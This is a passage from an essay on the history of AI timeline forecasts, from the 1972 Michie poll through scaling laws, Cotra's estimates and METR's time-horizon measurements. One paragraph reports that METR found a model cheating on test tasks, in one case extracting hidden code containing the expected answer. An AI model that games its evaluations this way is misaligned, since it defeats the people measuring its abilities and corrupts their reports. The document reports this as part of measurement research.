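By either count, the largest group in the 1972 poll expected to wait more than fifty years. Simon had forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and his deadline was then eight years away, but only one person in the poll chose ten years or less. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, whose medians are usually thirty to forty years.

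The poll is good evidence against the claim that researchers have promised human-level machines in twenty years ever since Dartmouth, but it does not show that the respondents forecast well. No machine had the general intelligence of an adult in 2022, so by Sotala's count 37 of the 63 respondents, or 59 per cent, gave dates that were too early.

The 1972 poll that Michie reported does not show what researchers believed in 1957, because the respondents had seen fifteen more years of slow progress. The answer choices were also crude, since someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to pick 20 or 50. *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, notes that Michie explained little about the method and may not have run the poll himself.

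The same people rated the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Some respondents must have taken the danger seriously while expecting it to be decades away, unless nearly all of those who saw a risk also expected machines within twenty years.

### A database of forecasts

Forty years later, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence, searched the literature for forecasts made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

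Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year. If the forecaster gave a range he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance he took that year. When someone predicted a machine slightly below or far above human level and gave no other date, he used the date unchanged. Then he and Sotala compared the years and reported four main findings:

- The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more.
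- Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put the machine 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 forecasts by non-experts (39 per cent).
- The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest.
- There was little sign that people predict the machine just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 forecasts they could check, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

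They had expected experts to do badly. People develop good judgement when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right, and neither is true of forecasting a machine that has never existed. They also distinguished insight from "grind", work that mostly needs time and money. A manager can estimate how long a large programming job will take, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Turing's estimate of the programming labour was about grind, but his child machine needed an insight that nobody had yet reached.

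The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, could not find a column in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet that recorded who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and three others were in both groups because each had made several forecasts in different ways.

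Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People trying to build a general machine were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect one in 10 to 25 years. The table compares the groups' optimism, but nobody can judge the accuracy of most of these forecasts until people agree that such a machine exists.

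AI Impacts (2015) had already found other problems. The group removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general intelligence. It also added some missing forecasts, for a total of 65. The database had counted Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitchell Kapor's bet against it.

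In the cleaned data, people before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long. The exception was a group of six forecasts from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with a probability of

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent

The earliest public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones. But six statements are weak evidence about a whole field, and Michie's poll of 63 people supports the opposite conclusion. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts in the database came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only five were from before 1971. The database is therefore much better evidence about futurists than about the people who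 built the first computers.

### Why failed forecasts look short

Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity between failed forecasts and other forecasts as a bad sign for recent ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this does not follow, because short-range forecasts have more chances to fail.

Suppose that thirty people make forecasts in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. Every time, ten of them say ten years, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. By the end of 2010, with no machine in sight, the failures are:

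| Forecast | Made in 1980 | Made in 1990 | Made in 2000 | Total failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 years | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 years | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Half the failed forecasts are for ten years, although only a third of all the forecasters said ten. The failed forecasts average 16.7 years and the full set averages 20, even though opinion never changed. In the database, the failed forecasts resembled the full set, so the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

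Memory distorts the record in a similar way. Suppose ten researchers in 1960 predict when a machine will do some job, and a machine does it in 2000. Their dates are 1970, 1975, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2000, 2010, 2020, 2025 and 2030. The forecasts are wrong by 17 years on average, but their average date is exactly right. If later writers quote only the three boldest forecasts, for 1970, 1975 and 1980, the average error rises to 25 years, and every forecast quoted is too optimistic.

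There are good reasons to expect this kind of selection. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people mostly publish opinions they think others do not share, and that people worry more about a machine due in ten years than one due in a hundred. An author writing about life in 2050 will mention intelligent machines if she expects them by then, but may not think to if she expects them in 2080. After comparing surveys with public statements, the group estimates that the effect shifts the median forecast by less than ten years.

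That comparison doesn't account for another kind of selection bias, because the people surveyed are mostly experts too. People who expect quick progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could shift expert forecasts by decades.

Surveys can also go wrong when the most enthusiastic people are the most likely to reply. In Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, 65 per cent of those who had attended conferences on general machine intelligence replied, compared with 10 per cent of a Greek professional association. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, but the overall median was still 2040. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this problem in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers,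 published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Opinion inside the field can also become very pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 Dartmouth conference held for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project, whose founders had conjectured that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Asked when machines would be able to do this, 50 of 123 people said in more than fifty years and another 50 said never.

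Simon was wrong about 1967, however many of his colleagues kept quiet. But selection bias is a reason not to treat his forecasts as the average opinion of 1957.

### Invented and misdated quotations

Some of the best-known forecasts may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about. He also claimed that the robot could explore the moon by itself for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

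Minsky was certainly optimistic. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That is much longer than the eight years given in the magazine, which people usually quote instead. Darrach's own name appears in Armstrong and Sotala's database, in the column they had mistaken for a list of experts.

Another famous forecast errs in the opposite direction. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found a source from the time, and there was no computer industry in 1943 for him to assess. IBM traces the story to 1953, when his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders that the company had expected five orders for its new 701 machine from a sales trip and had received eighteen. If that is the origin, the supposed forecast of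 world demand began as a remark about orders for one product on one trip.

A similar remark by Hartree is better supported. B. V. Bowden recalled Hartree telling him around 1950 that the three computers then being built in Britain could do all the calculations the country would ever need. This is still only Bowden's memory, published about twenty years later, but he named the speaker and described a conversation he had taken part in.

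Careful writers make smaller mistakes, such as dating Simon's forecast about "any work that a man can do" to 1965. Armstrong and Sotala list "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as Turing's prediction, but he forecast a much easier result for that date.

Such errors can make the early forecasters look either better or worse. Most are easy to fix, because a reader can check Simon's essay or Turing's article in a few minutes. Proving that Watson never said something is much harder. The best anyone can do is find the earliest printed version of the quotation and see how long after he supposedly said it that version appeared.

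### Von Neumann's remark after 1993

Ulam's sentence about a singularity is genuine and does not mention machine intelligence, but later writers have changed what people take it to mean. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted it in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The abstract, reproduced by Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, attributes the coming change to the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence".

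Vinge acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. But he also wrote that von Neumann had used the word "singularity", which Ulam's account leaves uncertain. People who quote Vinge's definition without his comment about ordinary progress make von Neumann look like an early forecaster of superhuman machines.

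In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil presented a shortened version of Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words, leaving out the part about changes in how people live. He used it to introduce his argument that progress is exponential. Von Neumann might have agreed, since his estimate for computers was exponential, but Ulam's sentence gives no rate of growth.

The two later meanings also differ from each other. Vinge's singularity could follow a single invention, even if technology had been advancing at a steady pace, while Kurzweil's depends on a long trend. A dated letter or a note of the conversation would show whether von Neumann had either meaning in mind. Without one, the *Fortune* essay remains the best guide to his views.

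### Money, publicity and a new discipline

Historians have also asked what the early forecasters stood to gain. Thomas Haigh, in a series of articles for *Communications of the ACM* between 2023 and 2025, treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand as well as a research subject. The name first appeared in the Dartmouth proposal, a request to the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, of which the foundation granted $7,500. McCarthy later admitted that he had chosen the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, because he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

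Researchers in a new field with a new name had to win over universities, sponsors and students, and large promises helped. The Navy's announcement about the perceptron is an obvious example. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

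The need for money can also make people cautious. Ten researchers and people from related industries, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como in June 1972 to discuss the dangers of intelligent machines. They predicted several risks but said it was too early to act on them. Powell (2023), in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. In Britain, the government was about to withdraw support from the field at all but two universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

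Money is a weak explanation for both bold promises and careful delay unless it is clear how it led to each. It could have led to both if researchers promised benefits to win grants and played down dangers to keep them. To test this, a historian could compare what the same person predicted in a grant application, a private letter and a technical paper from the same year. An application that predicted an earlier date than the letter and the paper would suggest salesmanship, while the same date in all three would suggest an honest mistake.

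The evidence suggests that Simon made an honest mistake. He presented his predictions to operations researchers rather than to a sponsor, and he still defended them in private email forty years later. McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth summer had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", which suggests that he too had believed it would be easier. This evidence doesn't rule out the influence of money, because people can sincerely believe something they profit from believing.

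Historians also disagree about what happened after the promises failed. A standard textbook describes the years from 1966 to 1973 as a dose of reality, and many writers call the next period the first "AI winter". Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist who wrote a history of the field, considered 1975 to 1985 a boom. Haigh argues there was no first winter, because the research community kept growing through the 1970s. Both sides can be partly right, since British funding collapsed while the American field grew. Yearly figures for grants, staff and students in each country would settle most of the argument, but Muehlhauser did not collect them.

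In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh stresses how little today's systems share with the founders' programs apart from the name. Simon expected machines to match people by following rules that programmers had worked out from human experts, whereas language models mostly learn from text. Someone who judges his forecast by its method as well as its outcome will give him much less credit for predicting machines that reason and converse than someone who judges only the outcome.

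Some of the best evidence may no longer exist. Muehlhauser wanted to ask the surviving early researchers what they had really expected, and to find a chart where the mathematician Edward Moore ranked his colleagues by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. He also hoped to read Minsky's rebuttal to *Life*, but did not know whether anyone still had a copy.

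## Comparison with forecasts based on measured scaling

The early forecasters mostly reasoned from a few working programs or from a comparison with the brain. A scaling-based forecast starts from a series of measurements. The forecaster chooses a quantity, such as operations per second, and fits a trend to its past values. The next step is to choose a threshold that stands for some ability and read off the date when the trend reaches it. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

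waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

A threshold eight times the present value is three doublings away, or six years for a quantity that doubles every two years. A forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low predicts a date 3.3 doublings too early. That error is nearly seven years at the same rate, but only 13 months for a quantity that doubles every four months, so a wrong threshold changes the predicted date less when growth is fast.

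### Moore's law and the price of computing

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on a chip for the few years in which chips had existed. The number had doubled roughly every year, to about 64. He extended the line by ten doublings to forecast about 65,000 components in 1975. Moore used a measured quantity, gave a rate and a date, and made no claim about thinking.

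In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, date the change to 1972 and put the new doubling time at 18 months. They list memory chips that grew from about a thousand bits in 1972 to 64 million in 1996, which is 16 doublings in 24 years. At Moore's original rate, a 1996 chip would have had about 140 billion components, roughly a thousand times the actual number, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Chips did keep doubling in size, but the rate slowed within ten years of Moore's forecast.

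The trend also depended on more spending on each step. Bell and Gray report that the price of a chip factory doubled about every three years, although each transistor still became cheaper because the factories made so many.

Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, found that computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. This is acceleration in the strict sense because the doubling time itself fell. The doubling time did not keep falling, however, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, later found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems.

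Gray noticed that published research in his field grew by only about 15 per cent a year, doubling every five years. Machines were improving much faster than people's output of ideas about how to use them.

### Matching computers to the brain

To get from Moore's trend to a forecast about intelligence, someone has to supply a threshold. Hans Moravec took his from the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second, and he knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated

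10⁷ × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ operations a second

In 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 he assumed 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second for every connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing by about 2020. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 cost $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, which is nearly Moravec's threshold but only 1/250 of Kurzweil's. The card was several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use.

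Bell and Gray used a third figure, from the engineer Peter Cochrane, of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ten terabytes of memory. They thought computers could match both by 2047. Growth of 60 per cent a year would make computers ten billion times as powerful in fifty years, but they called only a factor of 100,000 a safe prediction. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, although Bell and Gray had wearable machines in mind.

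Gordon Bell had checked some of his own earlier forecasts. In 1975 he had correctly predicted that a million-dollar computer system would sell for $8,000 in 1997, but his forecasts for software, such as speech recognition, had usually been too early. Forecasts that match hardware to the brain have the same weakness, because they estimate when a machine could run a suitable program if somebody had written one. Turing had already recognized in 1950 that the program was the harder part.

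### Power laws for language models

With systems that learn from data, researchers could measure the program as well as the machine. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3 means a typical probability of e⁻³, about 5 per cent, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

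With enough data and a model of the best size, the loss *L* fell with the amount of computing *C* used in training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Kaplan and colleagues measured *C* in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, and found C₀ to be about 3.1 × 10⁸. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability would rise from 5 to 7 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing.

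The formula contains no dates, so a forecaster needs a second trend for how fast computing grows. OpenAI found in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in 11 months and a millionfold in less than six years, if someone funded it.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula had to fail eventually, because it allows the loss to fall to zero and nobody can predict language perfectly. They also found a contradiction that would appear sooner. They calculated that ten times the computing was best used to train a model about five times as large on only twice as much data. If developers kept scaling this way, the formula for computing would eventually predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. This would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten.

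They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. OpenAI's GPT-3 used more than a third of that computing later the same year, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 44 times as much in 2024. By then developers had changed how they trained models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the model. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists them among the researchers who added a constant to the formula, so that the loss falls towards a lower limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions whose slopes differ between settings.

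Small gains look more important if the loss has a floor. If 1.5 of the loss were unavoidable, a fall from 3 to 2.67 would remove 22 per cent of the part that a model can reduce.

The formula does not predict what a model with a loss of 2 will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity in late 2026 and proposed it as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

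### Cotra's biological comparisons

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined trends in computing with thresholds from biology to estimate when someone could afford to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her lowest threshold was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years). Her highest was the computing done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Four other thresholds lay mostly in between.

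She gave each threshold a weight, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies' spending would grow. Her median date was about 2050, which she brought forward to about 2040 two years later.

Cotra's lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or 56 doublings. She spread her probability across them, acknowledging an uncertainty that Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly hidden by choosing one figure. Anyone who disagreed with an assumption could change it and recalculate the date. The lifetime threshold, to which she had given little weight, has since turned out to be too low. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, 38 times that threshold, and the model did not cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

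### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR based their measurements on how long people take to do tasks, not on the brain. They collected 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, took a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, took eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

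For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together.

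Most jobs demand better than an even chance of success. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the same data. If an AI agent had a constant chance of failing in every minute, one with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

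The original tasks all came from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other skills, including driving and operating a computer, though the data were often less reliable. Kwa and colleagues had already found evidence that horizons differ by a large factor between fields, so no single horizon describes what a system can do.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

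Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, as their threshold. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn a job's background as they do. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. Starting from 16 hours gives

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a month of work in 13 to 14 months, in spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that will take about 24 months, until March 2028. A year earlier, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide.

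The starting value is less certain than the calculation implies. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Measuring a horizon requires both tasks the system can do and tasks that are too hard for it, and researchers were running out of hard ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model at 5 hours would reach a month of work in about 20 months, and a model at 66 hours would reach it in about five.

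The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and researchers had estimated the rest. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised some recent values by up to a fifth.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the rapid growth from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in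 December 2024. It cannot explain the growth since then, because the relationship is close to a straight line above 30 minutes.

In June, METR (2026) found a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the runs in which the model cheated.

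### Old and new forecasts compared

| Forecast | Measured quantity | Fitted trend | Threshold | Stated uncertainty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Power available to society | Ten doublings in a century, then a square-root rule | The limit of thought | Called it a guess | 1921 |
| Wiener, 1949–50 | None | None | Factories without workers, mass unemployment | A range of ten years | 1959–1970 |
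| Turing, 1950 | Computer storage | None | 10⁹ bits, to hold an interrogator to 70 per cent | "I believe" | About 2000 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | None | None | Chess title, important theorem, admired music, psychology as programs | None | 1967 |
| Good, 1965 | None | None | A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual work | "More probable than not" | By 2000 |
| Moore, 1965 | Components on a chip | Doubling every year | 65,000 components | None | 1975 |
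| Moravec, 1998 | Computing per dollar | Exponential | 10¹⁴ operations a second | A range of ten years | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computing per dollar | Exponential, with a falling doubling time | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 | None | About 2020 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Loss on new text | Power law with exponent 0.050 | None | A factor of ten for where the law fails | None |
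| Cotra, 2020 | Computing for training | Falling prices, better algorithms, more spending | Mostly 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations | A probability for every year | Median about 2050 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Length of tasks | Doubling every 207 days | 167 hours | 80 per cent interval of about two years | Mid-2029 |

Adams is the only early forecaster in the table who claimed to have measured a trend, and his rule for extending it did not follow from the measurement. Turing gave a quantity and a threshold, but he worked out what engineers would need to achieve without fitting a curve to their past progress. The later forecasters had decades of data about chips and six years of results from language models.

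Learning systems also gave later forecasters a better reason to extrapolate. In 1957 each new ability needed a new program, so the Logic Theorist's success with logic was little help in predicting when somebody would write a champion chess program. Developers now improve many abilities at once by training similar systems with more data and computing power. Past returns from scaling are therefore some evidence about future returns, though training methods also keep changing.

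The other improvement is that forecasts based on measured scaling state ranges, but these ranges leave out much of the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues' two-year interval covers random variation in tasks and runs, as well as some choices of method. It does not cover a change in the trend or a difference between their tasks and real work, which they called the main sources of their uncertainty.

The choice of threshold still depends on judgement. No measurement shows that a machine becomes transformative at 10³⁵ operations or at 167 hours, just as none showed that a conversation needs 10⁹ bits. Forecasters also still use something easy to measure in place of something harder to measure. Simon thought that a chess champion would reveal how people think, and a reader of METR's chart may assume that a system able to finish a month-long test task can replace an employee for a month.

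A popular trend can also influence the people who produce it. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law and reports that AI companies compete for the longest time horizon. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the line rising.

### How forecasts made in the 2020s have scored

Experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on several well-defined questions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Their median was 12.7 per cent and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters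 with strong past records gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The squared-error penalties for the two Olympiad forecasts are 0.84 and 0.95 out of 1.

METR's long-run trend was also too slow. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives 5.6 hours eleven months later, in March 2026. METR reported at least 16 hours, nearly three times as long, although it had changed the tasks.

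In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon AI models would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

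That verdict may have been premature. In November the writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd meant tasks the models complete half the time, his estimate is above Cotra's median but within her range.

Other forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a chart projecting that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. Todd's estimate is about a week of work. The project has since revised its forecasts.

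The comparison is less certain for the speed of AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His highest figure matches METR's lowest, so he may not have been badly wrong.

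These examples are not a fair sample, because people write more about surprising results than about forecasts that were roughly right. They do include errors in both directions. Forecasters underestimated scores on fixed tests, while *AI 2027* assumed a much sharper acceleration in its chart than Todd's estimate suggests.

### Test tasks and real work

Critics of METR's chart mostly accept that the scores have risen, but disagree about what they mean. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people. One of METR's tasks, a payment system with a 3,000-word specification, takes them nearly 24 hours, but a task can be hard in other ways. AI systems fail at some puzzles about physical space that people solve in seconds, and machines can quickly do some jobs that would take people an extremely long time.

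Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involves other people or AI agents. Kwa and colleagues had listed these differences from real work themselves. To test whether the differences mattered, they rated the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Systems did worse on messier tasks, but improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones.

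The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times. A "16-hour" task could therefore take someone who already knows the program about one to three hours.

Naam compares test results with records of actual research at AI companies. He calculates that systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay a forecast, by about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon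 for real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the tests imply.

OpenAI's own account sounds more impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking 3 and 6 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, METR's formula gives:

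| Month | β | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 141 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the trend on METR's tests. The 80 per cent horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. On these figures, the agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, so OpenAI and Naam can both be right. The calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks per month. Researchers may also have started giving the agents different work as they came to trust them.

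Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### The case for and against continued scaling

The best argument for expecting the trend to continue is that it has already lasted through several changes of method. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that AI systems improved a great deal in 2025, largely without bigger training runs. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent that year. Most of this progress came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. A forecast based only on Kaplan's formula would have missed it. Chip makers likewise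 found new methods whenever an old one stopped giving results.

AI systems that help with AI research could also sustain the trend or speed it up. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

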